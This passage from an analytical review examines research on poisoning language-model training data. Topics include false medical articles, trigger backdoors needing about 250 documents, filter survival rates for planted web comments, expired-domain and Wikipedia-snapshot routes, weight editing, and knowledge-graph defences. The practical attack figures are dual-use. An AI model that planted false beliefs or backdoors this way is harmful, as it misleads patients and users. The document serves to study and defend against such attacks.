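*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper, was less reassuring, reporting that models still favoured an attacker's chosen product or factual claim after this kind of training. Both that paper and Graf and colleagues measured preferences between two named options, which is not the same as judging medical harm. Together they suggest that later training weakens planted beliefs but does not reliably remove them. If so, the 4.8 points would probably be smaller in a finished chatbot.

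Alber and colleagues also fed their articles straight into training, whereas real developers filter web text first. Graf and colleagues estimated how much false text would get through if someone posted it as comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they simulated false comments there, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed rules on features such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a language check, and 47.1% of those passed a quality check. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 0.13% of all pages would carry a false comment through the filters.

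That is a small share of pages but about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one recent corpus. Pages with genuine comments passed the last three checks only slightly more often than pages with false claims (7.2% versus 5.5%), so the filters evidently removed most pages for reasons unrelated to the false claims. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. This step preserved about two-thirds of the false claims that Graf and colleagues tested, though it removed cruder poison such as gibberish.

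These comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. An attacker would need about 21,000 surviving comments to match the million false tokens in the 0.001% experiment, which at a success rate of 0.13% means trying about 16 million pages. Full-length articles would require far fewer pages, but the attacker would need websites to host them, and the $5 in Alber and colleagues' estimate covers only the writing.

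The poisoned articles gave many kinds of bad advice about a concept, and reviewers counted any harmful statement as a success. The experiment didn't measure whether an attacker could make a model repeat a specific claim, such as a recommendation for one particular drug. Thousands of articles that agree on one claim might well be more effective than articles that contradict accepted medicine in different ways.

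The team calculated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a larger model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This extrapolation assumes that the share of false text determines the effect, whatever the size of the model.

Attackers may also have easier targets than training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for medical tools that look up documents or act as agents, prompt injection through a retrieved page or clinical note is often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data.

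### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues' defence leaves the poisoned model as it is and checks what it writes. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a passage and extracts its medical claims as triples, such as (aspirin, may treat, headache).
2. A smaller model, trained on searches of the medical literature, converts each term into a vector and finds the closest term in a knowledge graph. "Lung cancer" can then match "lung carcinoma".
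3. The software looks for the resulting triple in the graph. If the original claim was negative, it reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" counts as correct because the graph contains no triple stating that it does.
4. If a claim fails this check, the software flags it as possible misinformation.

Other researchers had extracted the graph, BIOS, automatically from PubMed. After removing synonyms, the team had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. These concepts can form about 236 million pairs, of which the graph connects fewer than 0.2%. Any positive claim about the remaining pairs fails the check, whether it is false, new or simply missing from the graph.

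The defence caught 91.9% of harmful passages, a measure called recall. Its F1 score was 85.7%. F1 combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of flagged passages that really are harmful:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.857\times0.919}{1.838-0.857}\approx0.80$$

Alber and colleagues themselves give 80.3%. Artsi and colleagues give 81.3%, which doesn't fit the other two figures and is probably a slip.

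With a precision of 80%, one flag in five is a false alarm, but precision depends on what share of the test passages are harmful. The team also reports that the defence classified 78.1% of passages correctly, which is enough to work out that share. Let h be the share of passages that were harmful. The defence missed 8.1% of them, or 0.081h. Its false alarms came to 0.919h × (1/0.803 − 1), or about 0.225h. Together these errors make up the remaining 21.9% of passages, so h is about 0.71.

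If all the figures come from the same set, about 71% of the test passages were therefore harmful, and the defence flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. The figures probably do come from the same set, because the results for three other versions of the defence, with a different graph or a different matching model, also give 71% or 72%. A program that flagged every passage in such a test would have an F1 score of about 83%, only slightly below the defence's 85.7%.

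In ordinary use, harmful passages should be much rarer. The table applies the same two rates, 91.9% and 56%, to 10,000 passages.

| Harmful passages among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,150 (as in the test) | 6,570 | 1,610 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 920 | 5,080 | 85% |
| 100 | 92 | 5,590 | 98% |

If 1% of passages were harmful, reviewers would have to check about 5,680 flagged passages to find 92 harmful ones, so they would have little reason to take any single flag seriously. NYU Langone describes the defence as potentially "robust protection" without accounting for these false positives. It also says the defence is easy to run on consumer-grade hardware, although the version the team tested sends every passage to GPT-4 for the first step.

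Some of the errors come from that first step, extracting claims from the text. The team's results for manually extracted claims imply a false-alarm rate of about 22% on a test set that was half harmful. This is much better, but if 1% of passages were harmful, 96% of flags would still be false. In another test, the researchers skipped the text, taking true triples directly from the graph and shuffling them to make false ones. Precision then rose to 100% and recall to 98.8%. The lookup therefore works well when the graph contains every true statement, but no medical graph does.

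A graph also falls behind as medicine changes. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collected 512 medical questions whose accepted answer had changed over the years, and found that eight popular language models did better on the older answers. Similarly, a check against a graph extracted from past papers can approve a treatment that doctors have abandoned and flag a correct statement about a new one. BIOS is also open to the same kind of fake paper as the Scorpius graph, because software built it from published abstracts.

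Triples also have no place for a dose, a group of patients or a phrase such as "without anaesthesia". The software might therefore reduce the fabricated study on skull surgery to the harmless claim that the operation treats a brain tumour.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) later handled gaps in the graph more cautiously. In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, they label a claim "unverifiable" and leave it out of the score if the graph lacks one of its terms. For other claims, their program looks for the shortest chain of links between the two terms and scores how well those links fit the claim, so it doesn't need an exact match. They used UMLS, a medical vocabulary database run by the US National Institutes of Health, with more than 23 million links. Alber and colleagues had also tried UMLS and found that it covered only about 11% of true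 statements, but they required direct links. Zhou and colleagues' scores agreed with doctors' judgements considerably better than those of other automatic methods. However, they tested ordinary models rather than poisoned ones, and they warn that the method needs a high-quality graph.

Leaving out unknown claims avoids many false alarms, but it also lets those claims through unchecked, and there may be many of them. In a small check of 20 answers about lung cancer per method, *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) could match only about a third of the extracted claims to a knowledge base. A fabricated claim about a new or obscure drug would probably go unmatched. Alber and colleagues' defence would flag it, along with most true claims about the same drug.

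## How many false documents it takes as models grow

Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 false articles. This holds only if an attack's effect depends on the false text's share of the training data. If it depends on the number of false documents instead, the 2,000 articles they used in their own corpus would still be enough. Those articles made up 0.001% of that corpus, which had roughly 100 billion tokens, and would make up 0.00005% of the larger one.

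### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models to find out which assumption holds. Most of the team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each model's training text, and ran every combination three times from different random starting points.

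Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that a model would learn to write gibberish after the phrase. To measure the attack's success, the researchers had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably garbled.

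The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the corpus, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. Halving or doubling the clean text made little difference, and models of all sizes learned to link the trigger to gibberish after a similar number of poisoned documents.

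Smaller experiments gave the same pattern. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned text made up from 0.1% to 5% of the added data, but the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also tried fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

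The figure of 250 is specific to one attack. A model processes texts in batches and adjusts its weights after each batch. When the researchers filled whole batches with German examples, the attack needed about four batches, or 4,000 examples. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments, so examples packed into the same batch are partly wasted.

Anthropic's summary limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest corpus was only about 250 billion tokens. The altered behaviour may not last, either. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, and an appendix reports that the team's pretraining attacks did not survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a gibberish trigger did survive that later training when 0.001% of 100 billion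 tokens were poisoned, but that attack used more than twice as much poisoned text.

### Competing with true documents

A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so however large the corpus grows, nearly every passage that contains the phrase continues with gibberish. The model has little else to learn about the phrase. A false claim about a drug, by contrast, competes with true documents about the same drug.

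In the invented example of drug A, 50 false documents against 100 true ones led a perfectly fitted model to write "gout" one time in three. If the number of true documents grows twentyfold with the corpus, 50 false ones would lead the model to write "gout" one time in 41. The attacker would need 1,000 false documents to get back to one in three.

That arithmetic describes an ideal model. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how real models, most of them small, treat contradictory text. The training text contained each of 5,000 maths problems twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the correct solution got about 49%, so the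 model did not favour the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models favoured it in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, models favoured it in 90%.

Krestnikov found much the same with Wikipedia paragraphs. Half of the text was genuine, and the other half had a fixed set of swaps, such as "Japan" for every "France". Models preferred the genuine version of a paragraph only 46–49% of the time. This suggests that fake papers which all make the same claim would mislead models more effectively than the varied bad advice in Alber and colleagues' articles. However, models slightly preferred the truth to one of the consistent false rules, for reasons that remain unclear.

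In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) took finished models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on text that mixed true and false versions of 52 well-established facts. When 10% of that text gave the false version, 5–9% of the models' answers were false. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which its results don't support. The models' earlier training is probably why well under half of their answers were false even when half the text was. Larger models were no more resistant than small ones.

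The percentages in *Layer of Truth* are shares of the text about the facts in question, so they aren't comparable with Alber and colleagues' 0.001% of an entire corpus. All the models also had the same amount of further training, so the number of false documents rose along with their share, and the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

### Count and share when the target is a belief

An earlier test had the same limitation. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, researchers planted text favouring an arbitrary or wrong answer to each of 100 comparisons, half about products and half about facts, such as which of two mountains is taller. This text made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, or about a million tokens per comparison if the researchers divided it evenly. Models from 604 million to 7 billion parameters shifted towards the planted answers without any trigger.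 But every model was trained on the same amount of text, and the researchers tested smaller shares of poisoned text only for an attack meant to make models produce gibberish.

Graf and colleagues varied the dose and the model size when they planted preferences between companies. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poisoned share, the largest model read 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest. At a share of 0.001%, the preference for the promoted company rose by 3 percentage points in the smallest model and by 11 in the largest. The table makes a comparison that Graf and colleagues don't, pairing models that read similar amounts of poisoned text but whose poisoned shares differed tenfold.

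| Poisoned tokens (calculated) | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, lower share |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 points | 709 million parameters, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
| 520,000–600,000 | 150 million, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 5–6 million | 150 million, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01%: +18.7 |

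Apart from the second row, the paired results are close. The last two rows are less informative because the effect levels off at around 20 points at every model size. For these preferences, the amount of false text predicts the effect better than its share of the training data does. However, the clean models had almost no preference between the companies, so the false text had little existing preference to counteract. It would be harder to change what a model says about aspirin if it had been trained on thousands of papers about the drug. The figures also describe models before chatbot training, which removed most of the effect in the larger ones.

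There is also evidence that the share of documents in the training text matters. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Its memory improved steadily only when they made up more than 30%. Gu and colleagues explain that a model with limited capacity reduces its overall error more by learning patterns in the web text than by storing rare facts, so it learns a fact only once the fact's frequency reaches a threshold.

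That threshold falls as models grow. In Gu and colleagues' measurements, it was proportional to M to the power −1.15, where M is the number of parameters. They found a similar trend in three families of published models, whose larger members could answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects. The number of times a fact must appear, n, is the threshold frequency f multiplied by the amount of training text D. If D grows in proportion to M, as it did when Souly and colleagues scaled up their models, then

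$$n = fD \propto M^{-1.15}\times M = M^{-0.15}$$

A model 20 times as large, trained on 20 times as much text, would need about 37% fewer appearances. That is fairly close to a constant number, even though the theory is about frequency. But if a developer trains a model of the same size on 20 times as much text, the threshold frequency does not change, so the attacker needs 20 times as many documents. Souly and colleagues saw no such dilution when they varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size, perhaps because their trigger had no competition. The calculation extrapolates from invented biographies, so it is only a rough guide to research claims.

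The minimum number of documents needed to implant a single false fact is also uncertain. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned finished models and found that they typically adopted a false fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, though less plausible facts needed more. For plausible facts, training repeatedly on 2,000 different documents worked about as well as training once on 40,000. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), training on 40 false facts produced a belief rate of 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. That paper studies how such training generalises, so the rates may not describe the trained facts alone.

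*Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding more documents about a fact to the training text consistently helped models learn it, but models still failed to learn some facts. Planted facts can also fade during continued training, as a false number did in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026).

### Why obscure claims look easiest

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that most of the knowledge in a web-scale corpus appears there only rarely. This is true of many research findings. Suppose that 20 papers exist on a little-studied compound. A corpus 20 times as large may still contain only those papers and some copies, while the number of pages about aspirin keeps growing. To plant a false claim about the compound, an attacker needs just enough documents for a model to learn the claim at all, and that number may stay nearly constant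 as models grow. If the claim is about aspirin, the attacker also has to add more documents as the amount of true text grows.

The experiments support parts of this inference. Krestnikov found that models tend to prefer a consistent falsehood once it outnumbers the truth. Similarly, in retrieval, *MIRAGE* (2025) found that a single planted document affected biomedical answers steadily less as the number of correct documents rose from one to five. But none of these studies planted comparable falsehoods about famous and obscure research topics in the same training run.

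In Churina and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, facts that are common in ordinary text shifted more than specialised ones. Their training gave every fact the same exposure, which removes the advantage an attacker would have on an obscure topic in a real corpus. Their facts also came from areas such as general knowledge and basic chemistry, so even the specialised ones probably appear in many true documents. Still, a shortage of true documents is evidently not the only thing that makes a fact easy to overwrite.

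Obscurity could also help a defender. If the number of documents about a compound suddenly rose from 20 to 500, a simple count would reveal the jump, whereas 500 extra pages about aspirin would probably go unnoticed.

### Getting false text into the corpus

In all these training experiments, the researchers put the false text into the data themselves. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two ways an outsider could do it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the pages, so whoever buys an expired address can change what later users download. Wikipedia releases periodic snapshots, and someone could time false edits so that a snapshot captures them before volunteers remove them.

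Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* calculates that this would be up to 0.27% of one open training corpus that drew 4.3% of its data from Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues reported that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer corpus, so the same edits would affect only about 0.004% of its documents.

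Web comments give attackers more opportunity. At the 0.13% success rate estimated by Graf and colleagues, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, 1.5 million pages for 2,000 comments, and 31 million for 40,000. It therefore makes a large practical difference whether poisoning depends on the number of false documents or on their share of the training data. These totals include pages with no comment section; on pages that have one, about 4% of the simulated comments got through.

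250 comments of 50 tokens each contain only 12,500 tokens, about a thirtieth of the text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, and neither they nor Graf and colleagues tested whether so little text would work. Graf and colleagues also didn't post anything on live websites, where protections against automated posting would lower the success rate. They found that advertisements, another way to place text on other people's pages, don't reach the training data, because the plain text that crawlers extract leaves them out.

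Developers' efforts to keep false text out are easiest to see in open projects. Graf and colleagues took the filters in their simulation from the published process behind Dolma 3. None of these filters checks whether a claim is true. The filters also work on whole documents, without separating a page's main text from its comments. The researchers caution that the major AI companies may filter differently.

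They propose filtering comments separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page to spot newly added text. These measures would do little against a fabricated preprint, because it would be the main text of a new page on a moderated site.

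## What a model trained on a false fact goes on to say and decide

A direct probe shows whether a model repeats a planted fact when asked about it. But a researcher is more likely to give a model a task that depends on the fact, such as writing a briefing or choosing between two drugs. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney tested the same models both ways and found that the probes were a poor guide to the models' decisions.

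### A guessing game with a fixed rule

Tian and Rizoiu further trained existing models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For each poisoned model, they trained a matched control in the same way, but with the true capital in those statements. For the two smallest models, they also trained a second control from a different random starting point, to see how often two models trained on the true capital disagree by chance.

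The researchers then used the models in a game called Guess the Capital, which the training text never mentions. A board has eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. A simple program sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is among four of the cards. The program then picks a card by a fixed rule, so its choice on a given board can change only if the model's answers change.

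Here is an invented board for France, built the same way. A 1 means that the question's list includes the city.

| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin (false) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Madrid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cairo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
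| Lima | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oslo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is the city's codeword, the set of answers that would be correct if that city were the capital. Any two codewords differ in exactly four places. A model that answers every question correctly produces 1010101, the codeword for Paris. If it gets only question 2 wrong, its answers differ from the Paris codeword in one place and from every other codeword in at least three. The program picks the closest codeword, so it still picks Paris.

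The answers for Paris and Berlin differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. If the model answers three of these as though Berlin were the capital, and the rest correctly, the program picks Berlin. If the model does this only on questions 1 and 2, its answers are 0110101. They differ in two places from the answers for each of Paris, Berlin and Tokyo, though Tokyo is unrelated to the planted claim. The program breaks the tie using the model's confidence in each answer, so it can pick any of the three cities.

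To measure confidence, the researchers compare the probabilities of the words "true" and "false" after a statement that the capital is in the list S. They do the same for the other four cards, S′:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\frac{1}{2}[\ell(S)-\ell(S')]}},\qquad \ell(S)=\log P(\text{true})-\log P(\text{false})$$

The answer counts as yes if p is at least ½. Subtracting ℓ(S′) cancels any general tendency the model has to favour one of the two words.

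### Most false answers do not become false choices

In the main test, the training text contained 1,000 false statements about each targeted country. The table gives averages over five training runs, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct probes | False card chosen (control → poisoned) | True card chosen (control → poisoned) |
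|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
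| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The direct probes compared the probabilities of the two cities' names as endings to a sentence about the capital. All eight models gave the false capital the higher probability almost every time (95.8–100%). But in the game, they chose the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their controls. Some of these rises are no larger than the variation between training runs. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rise was 2.4 points and the standard deviation across runs was 3.4.

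Much of the gap comes from how the question is asked. The smallest model preferred the false capital 100% of the time in direct probes and 94.5% of the time when choosing among eight names. The figure fell to 42.4% on a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, and to 21.3% in the full game.

The game's error correction probably explains the last drop. If each of the four separating answers had an independent 42.4% chance of favouring the false capital, at least three would do so on about 21% of boards, which matches the observed rate. The same calculation for the controls gives 6–7%, close to the observed 6.9%. A real decision that depended on a single answer would therefore go wrong more often than the game suggests.

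Asking a model to write out an intermediate step can also make it use a false fact that doesn't show up in its direct answer. When Tian and Rizoiu asked a poisoned model only for the currency of France's capital, it answered with the euro. When they told it to name the capital first, it gave London and the pound sterling. They put 231 questions of this kind to three poisoned models of 1.5 billion parameters. The false city's currency or continent came up 63 times when the model had to name the capital first, and once when it didn't. Only four questions passed the paper's strict checks, so these counts are a rough guide at best. The effect is still worth testing on current models, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer.

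### Facts that pass the probe

Direct probes can also miss false facts that affect a model's decisions. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when probed directly (11 countries in each of three training runs). Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true card to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the next size up. For the same facts, the two truthful controls differed in this way on an average of only 3 and 1.5 boards, respectively.

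A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how much false training changed the model's preference for the true name. In the smallest model, for the facts that passed, the true name's per-token advantage fell from about 100 million to one down to about 1.2 to one. The facts that failed shifted by a similar amount, but the model ended up slightly preferring the false name. Reporting the size of the preference would show this change, but wouldn't reliably predict the model's decisions. Across models and runs, the correlation between a fact's score and its effect on the game ranged from −0.63 to +0.77.

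Poisoning also caused errors that had no obvious link to the planted claim. The share of correct choices fell by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points, and in most of the models this drop was larger than the rise in choices of the false card. The tie on the example board shows one way this can happen. A model that answers partly for Paris and partly for Berlin can lead the program to choose Tokyo, a result that gives no reason to suspect a false claim about Berlin.

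The altered fact seems to explain the smallest model's loss of accuracy. That model's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions whose answers differed between the two capitals, and rose slightly on the others. The cause may be different for Gemma-2-9B, which lost the most accuracy. In a separate run with a lower dose, it got worse at both kinds of question, which suggests that the false training damaged its general ability to answer such questions.

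### Retraining on the truth

Developers who discover a planted fact may not be able to remove it by training the model further on text that leaves the subject out. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's studies, such training raised the number of prompts that the model answered with the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true statements worked better, at least for the fact itself. The researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained on false statements in place of the true ones, and corrected it with 2,048 training steps. It then preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons, but it chose the right card on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected from random picking. Control models given the same correction chose the right card on 88.4% of boards.

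According to the paper's summary, correction restores the factual answer but not the decisions built on it. But an appendix shows that before the correction, the poisoned models still chose the right card on 81.1–93.5% of boards, so the correction itself ruined their decisions. The mistakes rarely favoured the false capital, which accounted for 25 of 825 choices. After the correction, the models' yes-or-no answers were close to random. Even on questions that put the true and false capitals on the same side, where it makes no difference which one the model prefers, they were right only 39.1% of the time. The models seem to have lost a skill rather than kept a false belief, although the controls kept the skill through the same retraining.

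The finding is also narrow, resting on one small model, one type of fact and three training runs. The researchers planned nine combinations of model and type of fact, but dropped six before any poisoning because the clean models played too poorly. In two of the remaining three, some clean models lost the ability to play during the further training.

In a second version of the experiment, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would in a real corpus. Correction again restored the fact, and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. But some trace of the poisoning remained. When told to use the false capital, the corrected models chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for corrected controls.

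### The number fades and the story stays

Real misinformation often combines a story with a number. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences, in some cases just issuing a caution. They charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists.

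Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on these posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. (The paper's main text and appendix name different Qwen models; the one in the appendix, which has the details, has 1.5 billion parameters.) The false posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts for each of three training runs. None of the prompts contained the false claim, and ten didn't mention arson.

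| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of charges | Wrong decisions based on the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

Models trained on the false posts made the arrest claim most often when asked for a public briefing, in seven of nine answers. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave 183 as the number of arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. Training on corrected posts largely prevented the arrest claim, but those models got the number of charges wrong as often as the models trained on the false posts.

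To test the number and the wording separately, the researchers wrote new training passages that combined either number, 24 or 183, with either wording, charges or arrests. They found that the models had learned the two separately. Passages about arrests for arson led to the arrest claim in 58.3% of answers when the number was 24 and 66.7% when it was 183, while passages about charges never led to it. With either wording, the number 183 appeared in 41.7% of answers when the training passages contained it and never appeared when they didn't.

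The last column of the table comes from a different test. The researchers asked each model how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether the reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true number, 24, exceeds neither. As training on the false posts went on, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. Most of the 183s became 133s, which also exceed both thresholds, so those decisions stayed wrong. Wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. The false posts do not explain all of these errors, since models trained on neutral text also often answered 133 and made 68 wrong decisions.

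A fabricated drug trial has the same two parts, an effect size and the claim that the drug works. If the pattern carries over, a model could keep recommending the drug even when a search of its answers for the invented effect size finds nothing.

Correct information in the prompt helped more than retraining did. When the prompt explained which legal categories the police had distinguished, the arrest claim no longer appeared in any of the 12 answers from models trained on false posts, although three of those answers still gave a wrong number of charges.

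### Which false facts a model holds on to

Slocum and colleagues also tested more than direct answers, and planted facts influenced their models' behavior much more. They usually trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 machine-written documents about one false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One model learned that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked whether the false temperature affected the results. They ran tests like these for 24 planted facts of four kinds.

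| Kind of false fact | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of countries, in January 2025 | Models used it in tasks, and its internal traces looked like those of true facts |
| Plausible but false earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Models used it and defended it; the traces of three facts out of five looked true |
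| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Models mostly used it and defended it, but its internal traces differed from those of true facts |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Models used it in some settings, but often dropped it under challenge |

The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers inside a smaller model as it processed them. The classifier could detect a difference in a planted fact for reasons unrelated to truth, such as the style of the synthetic documents, so a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model treats the fact as false.

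Except for blatant errors, models mostly kept to the planted facts, even after the researchers told them that their training had included something false and throughout a four-turn debate with another model. Longer reasoning made little difference, as models switched between the false and true versions partway through at most 10% of the time. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, were no more resistant than small ones. The best predictor of whether a false fact was successfully planted was the probability the model assigned to it before training.

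The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models could recognise this when asked, but the notice weakened only the blatant errors. A label on a bad paper may therefore offer little protection once the paper is in the training data.

One of the 24 facts concerned medical research. It was the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval from the US drug regulator. The approval was actually controversial, and a recall followed. In a sample answer to a general question about how the regulator evaluates drugs for rare diseases, the model brought up Relyvrio and its supposed success unprompted. Testers can look for this tendency to bring up the planted fact. Asking models whether they held any surprising beliefs often revealed the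 fact, though partly because the synthetic documents had described the false facts as surprising. Changes to the training also made models mention these facts less.

Contrary evidence from a search tool substantially reduced the models' support for the planted facts. But false search results swayed models that had not been trained on false facts about as easily, so the reduction shows a tendency to follow search results more than a preference for the truth.

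Planted facts affected tasks much more here than in Guess the Capital, probably in part because the documents were more varied. The capital statements came from five sentence templates, while Slocum and colleagues used many kinds of document, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In their tests, more variety barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it use the fact much more in indirectly related tasks. An attacker who published varied fake papers would probably produce a smaller gap between what the model says and what it decides than the repeated sentences did.

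A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about a single false fact also made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up mineral. Most blatant errors were again hard to plant.

### Changing the weights without any text

Han and colleagues planted medical falsehoods by editing a language model's weights directly, without using any false documents. Parts of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table. They multiply a pattern of numbers k, which stands for something like "insulin", by a block of weights W, and the result steers the model towards "high blood sugar". The researchers calculated new weights W′ so that W′k steered it towards "low blood sugar" instead. This changed about 1.1% of the model's weights.

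The researchers tested 1,025 such changes. The model became much more likely to produce the false completions, even when they reworded the prompt, while its perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same. They also planted 1,048 falsehoods related to questions from a US medical licensing exam, and 36.0% of the model's answers changed. A changed answer isn't necessarily wrong, so the model's exam score may not have fallen by 36 points.

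Han and colleagues found that, by their measures, editing the weights worked better than fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues found the opposite with a newer editing method, which seldom affected what models did in related tasks. Han's team had planted single associations and mostly scored how closely the model's text matched them, whereas Slocum's team planted stories several paragraphs long and tested how models used them.

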